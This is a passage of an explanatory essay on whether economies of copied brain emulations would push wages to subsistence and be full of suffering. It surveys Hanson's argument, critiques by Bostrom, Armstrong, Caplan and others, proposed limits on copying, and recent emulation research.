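# Would economies of copied minds be full of suffering? The debate over Malthusian brain-emulation futures

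## Copied minds and the fall of wages to subsistence

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a human mind as software. Engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model accurate enough to behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls such an emulated person an "em"; an older word is "upload". No one has yet made an em. Economists and philosophers discuss ems mainly because, like other software, they would be cheap to copy. A company that needed a thousand accountants could train one and make 999 copies of her.

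Hanson has argued since 1994 that competition among copies would push wages down to roughly the cost of the computers that run them. Economists call such a state Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink towards subsistence when population can grow faster than output. The em population might reach trillions, so the quality of those lives matters a great deal. Hanson thinks most of them would be worth living. Some critics expect widespread suffering, and others expect workers who feel nothing, or who want to stay alive without enjoying life. Who is right also affects whether it would be good for such a civilization to spread into space.

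### Emulation, copying and speed

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguished emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would either have the memory or report that it did not.

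Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesize that the builders of an emulation would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, plus the local rules by which each part changes state, but would not need to know how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program. If nobody understands the brain well enough to redesign it, the first emulations will have ordinary human motives and abilities, so forecasters can apply ordinary social science, including economics, to them.

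Brain emulation is a long way off. *A connectomics milestone* (Google Research, September 2026) announced a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, the largest brain map so far. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the resolution of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the brain. A wiring map is also much less than an emulation. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that such a map gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of the cells.

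Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence that a model gets these things right. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) joined the wiring of a nematode worm to a virtual fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The combined model walked very much like a fly, although it matched no real animal. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons thinks the first human emulation could plausibly arrive within the next few decades, but not the next few years.

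An operator could copy an em by reading out its state and writing it into a second machine. The result would be two people with the same memories and habits, who would become less alike as their experiences differed. An em could also run at different speeds. Hanson (2012), in *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, assumes that cost rises roughly in proportion to speed over a wide range, so that running an em at a million times human speed costs about a million times as much as running it at human speed. At a thousand times human speed, an em would live through a year in under nine hours.

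### The contract lawyer

Hanson set out the wage argument in "If Uploads Come First", a 1994 essay in the magazine *Extropy*. He imagines an em who works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about whether more people like her should exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start from scratch while the original kept her possessions, her spouse and her job. Hanson thinks the lawyer might well agree if she judges that the copy would find its life worth living, by which he means better to have existed than not. Since the copy can practise law, her judgement depends on whether a lawyer's wages, plus the interest on any starting gift, would cover some minimum standard of living.

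Loans make the gift unnecessary. If wages are well above the lawyer's minimum, a copy could borrow the price of her own brain and body, repay it out of her earnings, and still prefer existing to not existing. Lenders have a reason to offer the money because a copy, unlike a child, can start work at once, without upbringing or schooling. The number of lawyers can then grow as fast as factories can build the hardware and clients can absorb the work.

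The same reasoning applies to each further copy. Every new lawyer adds to the competition and lowers the going wage, and the copying stops only when the wage reaches the least that the lawyer would accept on a copy's behalf. In Hanson's view, it would hardly matter if most ems refused to take part, provided that the willing ones were too numerous to conspire to keep wages up. A few willing ems could supply the whole market, so pay for every contract lawyer would fall to near the lowest wage that any one capable em accepts.

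The numbers in this example are invented and are not a forecast. Suppose clients spend a total of 100,000 a year on contract law, split equally among the lawyers. Running an em for a year costs 10, including repayments on her hardware. With 1,000 lawyers at work, each earns 100 a year.

Suppose one emulated lawyer would accept a wage of 12, with 10 to keep her running and 2 for whatever else she thinks a tolerable life requires. At a wage of 100, a copy of her is an excellent investment, and lenders keep paying for copies until there are about 8,333 lawyers and the wage is 12. Lawyers who won't work for less than 50, human or em, leave the trade long before then. Then an equally able rival appears who would accept 10.5. At a wage of 12, each of her copies earns 1.5 more than her minimum, so lenders pay for them too. The wage falls below 12 and the first lawyer's copies drop out. Eventually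 there are about 9,524 lawyers, all copies of the rival, each earning 10.5.

| Lowest wage any capable em accepts | Lawyers at work | Yearly spending on running them | Left over for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | about 8,333 | 83,333 | 16,667 |
| 10.5 | about 9,524 | 95,238 | 4,762 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 0 |

Replacing one lawyer with another adds fewer than 1,200 workers, but it cuts what the workforce has left after paying for its hardware by more than two thirds. The last row shows the lowest possible wage, because an em earning less than 10 cannot pay to keep running. Hanson distinguishes two limits at which wages could stop falling. At a "values" limit, such as 12 or 10.5 here, no capable em thinks copies are worth making at the going wage. At a "subsistence" limit, ems cannot live more cheaply, because a lower standard of living would reduce their output so much that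 they could not afford even that standard.

The illustration holds total spending on law constant for simplicity. Hanson expects total wealth to rise steeply while pay per worker falls, because the number of workers grows faster than wages shrink. Trades where no em has experience would follow the same path more slowly, with loans covering training as well as hardware. Human wages would fall too, since employers would not pay a person much more than an em costs for the same work. Humans would have to live on investments. Critics dispute several of these steps, including the assumption that governments would allow unlimited copying.

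Hanson's scenario also requires emulation to arrive before artificial intelligence can do most human work. That order now looks unlikely, because AI is advancing quickly and Schons estimates that human emulation is still decades away. But Hanson's argument for falling wages doesn't depend on that order, since it applies to any machine that can fully replace a worker and be mass-produced. If those machines are emulations, the workers earning the low wages would remember being human.

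### What copying selects for

Hanson also argues that the values of the em population would change. Without this change, wages would stop falling early, since few people who would make productive ems would agree to work for bare subsistence.

He begins with human reproduction, arguing that heritable values that lead to more descendants should spread over enough generations. He treats the falling populations of rich regions as a temporary departure caused by rapid change. This process is slow in humans. The few centuries of rising wealth per person cover only about a dozen generations, and children often reject their parents' values. Copying removes both obstacles, since a generation of ems takes only as long as building and loading a computer, and a copy starts with exactly the values of the original.

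As wages fall, the ems who keep multiplying are the capable people willing to work for little, those "who value life even when life is hard", in the words of the *Extropy* essay. In the illustration, the lawyer who wanted 12 was no worse at law, yet soon nobody in the profession shared her attitudes. Hanson expects the dominant values among ems to become those of the few initial uploads with the most extreme values. Investors would speed this up by seeking out such people, since they are the most likely to repay a loan. He mentions that someone might try to reshape values faster with drugs or even torture, but says he does not advocate these methods and suspects that normal human variety would make them unnecessary.

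Hanson does not expect ems to end up as poor as possible, because the lowest bidders do not win in the long run. Over many rounds of copying, he expects the families of copies that earn the highest long-term return on all their investments to grow, and he counts leisure as an investment along with skills and new copies. Ems who are reluctant to copy themselves lose ground. So do those who copy themselves wildly because they like the company, since they are numerous for a while but then fall behind in wealth and, later, in numbers.

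On this account, spending on what Hanson calls "frills" disappears, meaning consumption that does not pay for itself in long-term productivity. If evenings with friends cost an em 1 unit a year and raise her output by 2, her family of copies has more to invest, and the habit spreads. A hobby that costs the same but raises her output by only 0.5 is a frill, and families that indulge in it shrink relative to the rest. The pleasure of either activity affects the outcome only to the extent that it makes ems work better. This forecast is more hopeful than maximal poverty, but the comforts last only as long as they remain profitable.

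### What subsistence means for an em

A human at subsistence spends nearly everything on food and shelter. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's later book, explains that an em's subsistence wage instead covers energy and the rent on a computer. A faster em pays more per hour of clock time but experiences more time in that hour, so if cost rises in proportion to speed, an hour of experience costs about the same at any speed.

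Material luxury would be nearly free, but time would be scarce. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, describes virtual worlds in which penthouses and feasts can appear out of nothing, with no dirt and no hunger. An hour of rest uses as much hardware as an hour of work and earns nothing, so an em close to subsistence could live in a palace and seldom have time to enjoy it. Alexander also says that wages this low might leave ems with little or no leisure.

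Copying could make what ems remember and report about their lives differ a good deal from most of their experience. In his 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who works only two hours a day. Each morning his employer makes a thousand copies of him, each copy does one two-hour job, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off, and the employer copies him the next morning. Every plumber therefore remembers a leisurely life. But the copies have worked 2,000 hours between them, and if the survivor is awake for another 14 hours, more than 99% of the waking hours lived that day were working hours.

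An em could stop working altogether by running more slowly. Alexander gives the example of an em that has saved $10 and whose computing costs $100 a year at normal speed. At a thousandth of that speed, computing would cost ten cents a year, which the savings would cover indefinitely if invested at 1%. The retired em would experience about one week for every twenty years outside. It would probably not last long in subjective time, because a war or some other disaster would eventually reach the data centre.

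### *The Age of Em*

Hanson expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), which works out a whole society from the same premises. He assumes that emulations are cheap and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, then applies standard results from economics and the other sciences to topics ranging from cooling pipes to swearing. Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, observes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the result is a single self-consistent scenario, not a survey of possible futures. Hanson puts the chance of this exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand, but he expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his main assumptions and at least 10% of all futures.

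The book is more specific about wages than the essay. Hanson expects that once about 1,000 humans have become ems who compete for jobs, and 1,000 useful small adjustments to their minds are available, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and utilities. That range is looser than "subsistence" suggests. If an em costs 10 to run, as in the example of the lawyers, it could earn up to about 40, which would leave a fair amount for leisure or comfort. Differences in pay between workers would also mostly vanish. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib, quotes Hanson's reasoning that the most skilled em is as easy to copy as any other, so talent is no longer scarce and employers need not pay extra for it. Employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

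Most of the wages go to about 1,000 "clans", each made up of all the copies of one original human. Clan members are about as exceptional as today's Olympic gold medallists and heads of state. They tend to be workaholics, perhaps on the job for 12 hours of each subjective day, and most have a subjective age of 50 or more, when productivity peaks. The typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a human and works in a virtual office in one of a few hot, dense cities. Copies called "spurs" do most of the work. They are created at the start of the working day and end or retire by the end of it. After a few subjective centuries, a mind becomes too inflexible to compete and has to retire.

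Because factories can produce workers as well as machines, the economy doubles every few weeks instead of about every 15 years, as it does today. The era might last only a year or two in human time but feel like millennia to fast ems. Biological humans earn no wages but grow rich on their investments. They live at the margins of a society that is grateful to them but doesn't respect them much.

Hanson concludes that the em world does well on utilitarian criteria. Ems are poor because they earn little more than they cost to run, but they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or sickness, and he adds that productive people tend to be happier. The 1994 essay offers a different defence, that an em who chooses many poorer copies over one richer self has shown which she prefers. Much of the dispute is about whether such a preference is evidence of how the copies fare.

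### Suffering-focused ethics and three answers

How much suffering it would take to condemn an em economy depends partly on the observer's moral view. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give foremost priority to reducing suffering. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, note that the main concern is usually severe suffering rather than discomfort, and that no sharp line separates these views from others. The strictest version, strong negative utilitarianism, holds that only the reduction of suffering counts. Weaker versions also value happiness but rank it lower. Animal Ethics' *Suffering-focused ethics* states that reducing suffering of a given intensity and duration matters more than increasing happiness of equal intensity and duration. On such a view, a small share of tormented lives among trillions could outweigh the contentment of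 all the rest.

Only some of Hanson's critics, such as the essayist Brian Tomasik, reason this way. Alexander finds it hard to fault, on utilitarian grounds, a world whose workers are happy to work 18 hours a day because employers picked people who feel that way. He objects instead that such a world would discard much else that humans value. Caplan complains that Hanson neglects the welfare of biological humans.

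Life at an em's wage could broadly be one of suffering, indifference or contentment. Ems might agree to miserable lives because they would rather exist than not, and falling wages would select for those who agreed. They might instead feel little about their working lives either way or, in a possibility that concerns Bostrom, have no experience at all. Hanson expects contentment, because employers would copy people who like hard work and could keep them comfortable cheaply. The wage argument is compatible with all three, since the lawyer who accepts 10.5 may love contract law, feel little about it, or hate every hour and still prefer it to not existing.

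## Whether wages would fall so far, and what could prevent it

Hanson's forecast depends on several conditions. Governments would have to let people make as many copies as they can pay for, and let investors own the hardware and lend to new copies. Neither workers nor states could band together to limit the number of copies. Emulation would also have to arrive before AI that does the same work for less. Hanson accepts that these conditions could change. In a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes on Econlib, he tries to work out what is likely to happen "if no special effort is made to avoid it". Much of the debate is about how large that effort would have to be.

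### Why Malthus was wrong about the last two centuries

Malthus published his theory shortly before average incomes began a long rise, so anyone who revives it has to explain why it failed. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) attributes this rise to the economy growing faster than the population. Bostrom (2009) later put population growth at just over 1% a year and economic growth at about 3%, so income per person could rise by about 2% a year.

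Bostrom thinks the gap exists because humans reproduce slowly and don't want as many descendants as possible. A couple can have only about one child a year, and the child needs about fifteen years to mature. A man trying to maximise his descendants would donate to sperm banks at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because human desires evolved under older conditions and have not adapted to contraception and welfare states. Like Hanson, he expects selection would favour larger families if present conditions lasted long enough. He cites the Hutterites, a religious community opposed to birth control, whose women have nine children on average.

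Copying would remove the delay of biological reproduction, and Bostrom estimates that an em population could double in days or less. Growth would not slow much if ems had only a weak desire to be copied, since a few willing ems are enough. In *Superintelligence 18*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one participant suggested that the easiest ems to recruit for copying would be egoists who do not identify with their copies and so care little what happens to them.

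Some people doubt that Malthus was right even about earlier centuries. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a LessWrong post by the computer engineer Wei Dai, started a long argument about this. One commenter saw little evidence that most past societies lived close to the limit of their resources, and another pointed out that Tuscany did not regain its peak of 1350 until 1850. Defenders of Malthus replied that income per person hardly grew for a million years. Wars, plagues and bad government may well have kept populations below the limit for centuries at a time. But human populations take generations to recover from such shocks, while ems with spare hardware could replace their losses within days.

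### A guaranteed income under free copying

Bostrom argues that a government programme to keep ems out of poverty with a basic income would quickly go bankrupt if they could copy themselves without limit. Suppose the em population doubles every day and the economy doubles every month, roughly the pace Hanson expects. After 30 days there would be about 1.07 billion times as many ems but only twice as much wealth. A fund that started by paying each em $1 million a day and grew with the economy would then pay each about a fifth of a cent a day.

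Factories could not build computers that quickly, so the real population would grow more slowly than this. The programme would still fail, because someone could make another copy and claim for it as long as the payment covered the cost of running it. The payment would shrink until it fell below that cost.

Settling space would not save the fund. Bostrom notes that even a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only polynomially, while an unchecked population grows exponentially. After a thousand years, the volume it occupied would be growing by about 0.3% a year, more slowly than the human population grows now.

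In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a society in which humans and digital minds draw on the same fund. An equal payment to everyone would fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments based on benefit would go mostly to the digital minds, because the sum that keeps a human alive for a day might run a digital mind for a year. To keep humans alive, the state would have to favour them over minds with an equal or stronger claim, or restrict copying.

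Shulman and Bostrom think that if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would soon regulate the practice and people would accept the restrictions, even though limits on reproduction sound oppressive. To limit copying, a government could require a bond large enough to meet the new person's needs, or issue a fixed number of permits. It could also make people share their vote with their copies, so that nobody could win an election by copying themselves.

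A quota would raise wages without necessarily making the workers better off. In the example of the emulated lawyers, clients spend 100,000 a year in total, so each lawyer would earn 100 if the government allowed only 1,000 of them. But if the government auctioned the permits every year, a lawyer willing to live on 10.5 could bid up to 89.5 for one. The bidding would leave her as poor as before and pass the gain to the government. A quota helps the workers only if they keep the permits or share in the proceeds. A bond avoids this problem if the money belongs to the copy and her creditors can't touch it.

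### Other ways to avoid subsistence

Workers might try to agree to limit their own numbers. Hanson assumes that ems have not organized to avoid competing with each other, but he also expects about 1,000 clans to earn most of the wages, and 1,000 clans could negotiate more easily than trillions of individuals. An agreement might still achieve little, as the example of the lawyers shows. Once every working lawyer is a copy of the woman who accepts 10.5, her clan has a monopoly and could refuse to work for less than 50. But the lawyer who wants 12 would then find copying profitable again and undercut them. The clan could therefore hold out only for just under 12, unless the agreement also bound every capable em who was not practising law.

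Dai's post lists six ways humanity might avoid subsistence incomes. The post is mainly about ordinary population growth, and some of the six would help ems less than humans. Hanson replied to several of them in the comments.

| Dai's scenario | How incomes would stay up | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton | A world government or superpower limits population everywhere | No such power exists, and it could become a tyranny |
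| Strong security | Nations or smaller groups limit their own numbers and keep outsiders out | Hanson replies that the typical person worldwide could still be poor |
| Non-human capital | States that spend too much on people and too little on machines lose power, so successful states limit population | Hanson thinks it conflicts with the economics of growth |
| Unlimited growth | New physics, or new kinds of value, let wealth grow for ever | Hanson estimates the limits from known physics and expects growth to end |
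| Selfish memes | Ideas that spread by drawing people away from reproduction keep winning | People who resist such ideas leave more descendants |
| Disasters | War, disease or other shocks keep cutting numbers | An em population could recover very quickly |

Strong security seems the most promising of these for a single community. A well-defended city could cap its em population and live comfortably on its own capital. This would not help ems outside the city, however, and a community that copied freely would soon have a far larger population. For most ems to live well, most of the world's hardware would have to belong to communities that cap their populations.

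Dai argued more broadly that anyone making a confident forecast has to rule out all of these possibilities, as well as the ones nobody has thought of. Hanson answered that he was giving his best estimate, not claiming near-certainty, and that he was mostly predicting median income. Dai objected that the average matters too. If one individual received half the world's income and everyone else lived at subsistence, the average would be about twice subsistence while the median would still be at subsistence.

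Caplan relies on the same distinction in an earlier post on Econlib (2011). He accepts Hanson's forecast for wages, but argues that humans would stay rich because they would own land, capital and many robots. His slogan is "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, an economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. If investment returns kept pace with an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year.

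Several of Caplan's readers pointed out that someone who began with no savings would still have none. One added that robots would compete for land and push rents far beyond what most people could pay. Another thought that artificial wombs might let humans multiply until they were poor too. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a future in which most humans scrape by on small savings or state support. The host of the reading group thought this unlikely as long as humans hold some investments, nobody takes most of their property, and the human population does not grow extremely fast.

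Governments could deal with the lack of savings by giving every living human a stake in advance. Unlike a basic income for ems, this would have a fixed number of recipients, and it could cost very little. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that 0.01% of a vastly richer economy might give people most of what they want. The grant would not help the ems, who make up nearly the whole population in Hanson's scenario. Caplan cares much less about them than Hanson does, so he can call this a good future while agreeing with Hanson about em wages.

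### One income for each family of copies

A participant in the *Superintelligence* reading group proposed a way to keep a basic income solvent without forbidding copying. The government would give rights to "citizen units", each made up of one original person and all the copies descended from them. Every unit would receive a fixed number of votes and perhaps a constant share of the economy, however many members it had. If there were 1,000 units, each would get a thousandth of the fund, and an em who made a million copies would split her unit's share among more members without reducing what other units received.

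But copies change over time, and some would want to leave their unit. If every departing copy could found a new unit with its own income, people could multiply their claims by splitting up, and the fund would still run out. The proposer suggested a yearly quota of new units, tied to economic growth. Copies who missed out would have to wait for independence, either in their old unit or by running very slowly until a place came up.

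Other participants thought that the more productive units would eventually take resources from the rest by force, hacking, persuasion or politics. The proposer replied that he was assuming a monopoly of power that could enforce the law between units. His critic answered that almost any arrangement would work on that assumption, and that it leads back to a singleton.

The critic also observed that most individuals might live in the most crowded units. If 999 units have ten members each and the last has a million, about 99% of individuals belong to the last one. Its members would be just as poor, even if they chose their poverty in the sense that their original chose to copy herself. The proposal protects careful families from reckless ones but does little for the people the reckless families create.

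### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom's remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. His main worry is the loss of what he calls eudaemonic agents, who are conscious and do things for their own sake, such as joking, playing games and enjoying friendship. If such activities bring no competitive advantage, agents who abandon them will multiply faster. Bostrom thinks nobody has good grounds for ruling this out, though he does not claim it will happen.

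He doubts that a society could prevent single-minded competitors from appearing. Software checks could catch copying errors, but people also change as they learn and acquire new abilities. Stopping every dangerous change might require a society that banned experiment and never changed. In any case, some people alive today would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure to get ahead.

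Bostrom therefore proposes to change what competition rewards. A singleton could tax minds built purely for efficiency, subsidize those that live fuller lives, and ban a few of the most dangerous types. Efficient but joyless systems could still do useful work, so long as they did not crowd out the others. He does not expect markets to achieve this alone. Millions of people might want playful minds to exist in the distant future, but too few would contribute, because each would know that one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference.

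A single country could adopt the same policy, but Bostrom expects its rivals to overtake it. Suppose one country's economy doubles every 30 days, while another's doubles every 33 days because of its humane taxes. If they start out equal, the first will be more than four times as large after two years. The second might foresee this and abandon its policy early. A singleton can accept lower productivity because it has no rivals.

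This power could take many forms, including a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine or a shared moral code that people reliably enforce. One of Dai's commenters compared a weak version of it to the human body. Cells could divide until they ran short of food, but chemical signals stop most of them before then. The immune system kills many of the cells that keep dividing, though these controls sometimes fail and cancer develops.

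Bostrom acknowledges that a singleton could also make an oppressive regime global and permanent. No outside power would exist to punish its mistakes or shelter its victims. Whether it would be better or worse than Hanson's competitive economy depends on whether it used its power to secure good lives for ems or to force them to live miserably. In the reading group, Hanson also objects that universal abundance requires strong limits on population, which deprive other people of the chance to exist. This objection matters only to those who think that creating a poor but worthwhile life is good.

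### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

All of this assumes that someone can build an em. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a model of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons, controlling a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model cannot form memories because it has no rules for changing its connections. After Google Research and its partners released their larger fly map in September, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined them and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. One popular demonstration shows a fly playing the rhythm game Beat Saber, but its creator said the fly had learned only one track and made little use of vision.

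Work at the human scale is much cruder. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Schons explains that they guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, and that the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes a newer project that will record people's brain activity with MRI and magnetic sensors and use the results to build a predictive model. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that data collection will take five years and that the project's usefulness and feasibility are still in question. Such scans are far too coarse to show individual synapses, so the model would not be an emulation in Hanson's sense.

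*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names experimental data as the main shortage, so better computers alone would not be enough to emulate a brain. It notes that nobody has yet recorded the activity of any animal's whole brain at single-cell resolution. Schons thinks a good emulation of an insect or a small fish could arrive in three to eight years. His optimistic estimate for a human is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and he says the date could slip by 20 to 50 years.

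Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because their builders will have to combine data from many brains. In Hanson's scenario, employers copy particular people for their skills and their willingness to work, but a generic brain would have no career and no earlier self to agree to the copying. It would also need to learn. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, identifies the rules by which brains change over hours and days as the critical unknown. If engineers got those rules slightly wrong, the memo suggests, an em might resemble the original person after long drug use, recognizable but with altered moods and habits of learning.

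### AI has arrived first

AI already does much skilled intellectual work, but nobody has emulated even a mouse brain. The memo estimates that even with superintelligent AI, the first human emulation would take roughly another year, and probably longer, because scanning and testing brain tissue is slow physical work. Ems would therefore enter a labour market in which AI was already doing skilled work.

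The argument about wages still applies with this change of order, and Shulman and Bostrom apply it to digital minds in general. But it depends on AI being able to replace people almost completely. As long as some valuable tasks need a human, cheap AI can raise the pay for those tasks, because clients have more money to spend on them. The arguments about ownership, basic income and limits on copying also apply to AI, though AI systems will have claims of their own only if they have interests that count morally.

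Hanson's picture of the workers applies less well to AI systems, because it depends on the workers being copies of people who knew what the work was like. An AI system has no human original who agreed to the wage. At present, companies own these systems and pay only for their computing, so the savings go to owners and customers.

Ems might not find work at all. The memo estimates that an early em running at human speed would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100 GPUs, a common AI chip. At 20,000 GPUs per em, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 ems. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour, one em would cost $40,000 an hour to run. For a copy of a lawyer who bills $400 an hour to break even, that cost would have to fall a hundredfold. Cheaper chips would not be enough, because they would make AI cheaper too. To earn a living, an em would have to do more valuable work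 than AI could do with the same hardware. A large em workforce would therefore require much more efficient emulations, restrictions on AI, or customers who insisted on a human mind. Without any of these, the few ems would live on savings or charity, and their number would depend on how many people wanted to pay for them.

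## Wanting to live and having a life worth living

If a large em workforce did form at wages near running costs, its members would be poor. Hanson thinks their lives would still be good, mainly because ems would agree to exist and would go on making copies of themselves. He takes people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, and concludes that most ems would probably have lives worth living. He also argues that it is good to add such lives to the world, and that an em economy would add trillions. Critics have attacked each step, especially the link between choosing a life and its being good.

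### The argument from choice

In *Extropy*, Hanson likens an em who chooses many poorer copies over one richer self to parents who choose the expense of children over the leisure they could have without them. The comparison doesn't give his argument enough support, because parents' willingness to give up leisure shows that they value having children but is little evidence that the children are glad to be alive. An em can judge this better, since the copy will share her tastes and remember making the decision, though she is still judging a life that someone else will lead.

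Besides appealing to choice, Hanson predicts in *This is the Dream Time*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that our distant descendants will live near subsistence and "will be basically happy in such a world". He gives no argument there for the happiness. In the reading group *Superintelligence 18*, he objected to a comparison between poor ems and slaves, writing that most humans who ever lived were poor and that a typical poor person's life was not like a slave's. He added that ems would escape hunger and sickness. Another participant replied that this benefit is fixed and that further luxury can't increase it much.

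A participant in an online discussion asked Hanson whether people should try to prevent the em future or bring it about. Hanson said it depended on the alternative. Compared with life now, he said, ems would add trillions of worthwhile lives to the billions of humans who would exist anyway, and that sounded good to him. This conclusion assumes that adding happy people is valuable, and someone who disagrees with that could reject it while accepting everything else in his argument.

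### Subsistence in history

In a passage Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson also reminds readers who find subsistence wages frightening that almost all animals, and almost all humans before the last few centuries, lived on the equivalent, and that a billion people still do. He calls this "by far the usual case" historically.

Caplan asks how a middle-class American whose child was going to earn a subsistence wage would react to hearing that nearly every animal that ever lived shared that fate. He thinks the parent would feel worse.

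This works as a reply to Hanson's attempt at reassurance, but it doesn't show that the child's life would be bad. The parent is comparing a poor life with the comfortable one the same child might have had, and would hardly conclude that the child should never have been born. Hanson is comparing a poor life with no life, which is the relevant comparison for most ems if the alternative to a large, poor population is a much smaller one.

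The appeal to history is also incomplete, because the fact that poverty was normal doesn't show whether poor lives were good. Surveys offer some evidence. Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses the Gallup World Poll, which asked people in many countries about their standard of living. People in poorer countries tended to be less satisfied with it, and satisfaction rose smoothly with income instead of jumping at some poverty line. This is evidence against the idea that the poor don't mind being poor. But people can be dissatisfied with their standard of living and still be very glad to be alive, and the poll question covered only the former.

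Poverty among ems would also be milder than past poverty in some ways and possibly harsher in others. Roughly half of all children born before modern times died before adulthood, and ems would be spared that, along with famine and infection. But historical subsistence often left people with more than they needed to survive. The economic historian Gregory Clark points out in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that a Malthusian population stops growing when deaths equal births, which can happen well above the edge of starvation. In England, dirty cities kept wages up by raising the death rate. Disease would not limit the number of ems, so any income beyond bare survival would have to come from something else, such as the wages of up to four times running costs that Hanson allows for.

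### Armstrong's objection

In a 2012 LessWrong post, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute predicted the "mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads". He accepted Hanson's economics and argued that competition would favour ems who want to live and will work for an expected wage close to subsistence. But wages vary with luck. An em with no savings who earns slightly less than expected can't pay for her hardware, and if she charges extra to cover insurance, a cheaper rival takes her job. Over many rounds, most ems would die this way even though they wanted to live.

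Armstrong objects to killing people who want to live and to a world that offers them little choice, as well as to the pain they might feel. His point about selection also undermines the argument from choice. If the economy copies only people with a strong wish to live, every em will have that wish, whether its life is pleasant or miserable. Because the wish would result from how the economy picks its workers, it would be weak evidence of how they feel.

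Hanson answered in the comments that Armstrong seemed to think the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had lives not worth living and should never have existed. Hanson said Armstrong must then regard people like himself as a rare exception, and might wonder whether his own existence justified all the suffering of his ancestors. He suggested that Armstrong would want to stop future change so that people very much like him stayed in charge. Hanson also said that any competitive world contains plenty of death, broadly defined, but that whether individuals feel terror depends on their psychology and how they think about ending.

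Armstrong replied that he would prefer past lives to have been better, "rather than there were more of them". He denied wanting to freeze the world and hoped for change in many directions, with more excitement, freedom and fun. To avoid the Malthusian scenario, he would gladly accept a future without mathematicians, men, academics or any copy of himself. He agreed that Hanson's analysis was useful for choosing policies, though he felt that Hanson's presentation sometimes made the default outcome look attractive.

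Armstrong's answer leaves Hanson's question open, because someone who wishes medieval peasants had lived better may or may not think their lives were worth living. Another participant suggested that a moral theory need not cover the past, as long as it gives consistent guidance about the future. That avoids the awkward question of whether our ancestors' lives were worth living, but it doesn't help with ems, who would live in the future.

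Hanson's challenge can be made stronger. Natural selection also favoured humans who wanted to stay alive, so if selection discredits an em's wish to live as evidence that its life is worth living, it should discredit everyone's. To some extent it does, since few people would take a drowning man's struggle as proof that his life had been happy. But evolution shaped human desires and pleasures together over a very long time, and people often decide what they want next based on what they enjoyed before. Copying would work much faster. It would select, from existing people, the few whose wish to live best withstands bad conditions, and they might include people who want to live whether or not they enjoy their lives.

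### Wanting and liking

Experiments show that animals can strongly want something that does not make their lives better. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner of McGill University implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals press a lever to receive a small current. When the electrodes were in certain places, the rats pressed the lever repeatedly, and in later experiments some rats pressed thousands of times an hour. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy reported in 1965 that rats with a limited daily period in which to press for food or brain stimulation could choose the stimulation so often that they starved.

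Many scientists concluded that the current caused intense pleasure. Kent Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, came to doubt it. He judged pleasure by facial expressions instead of by how hard an animal works. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, much as human babies do. In 1989 Berridge, Isabel Venier and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all of the dopamine supply to part of the brain in a group of rats. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. But when the researchers put sugar water into their mouths, the rats licked their lips as before, so they seemed to still like sugar even though they no longer seemed to want it.

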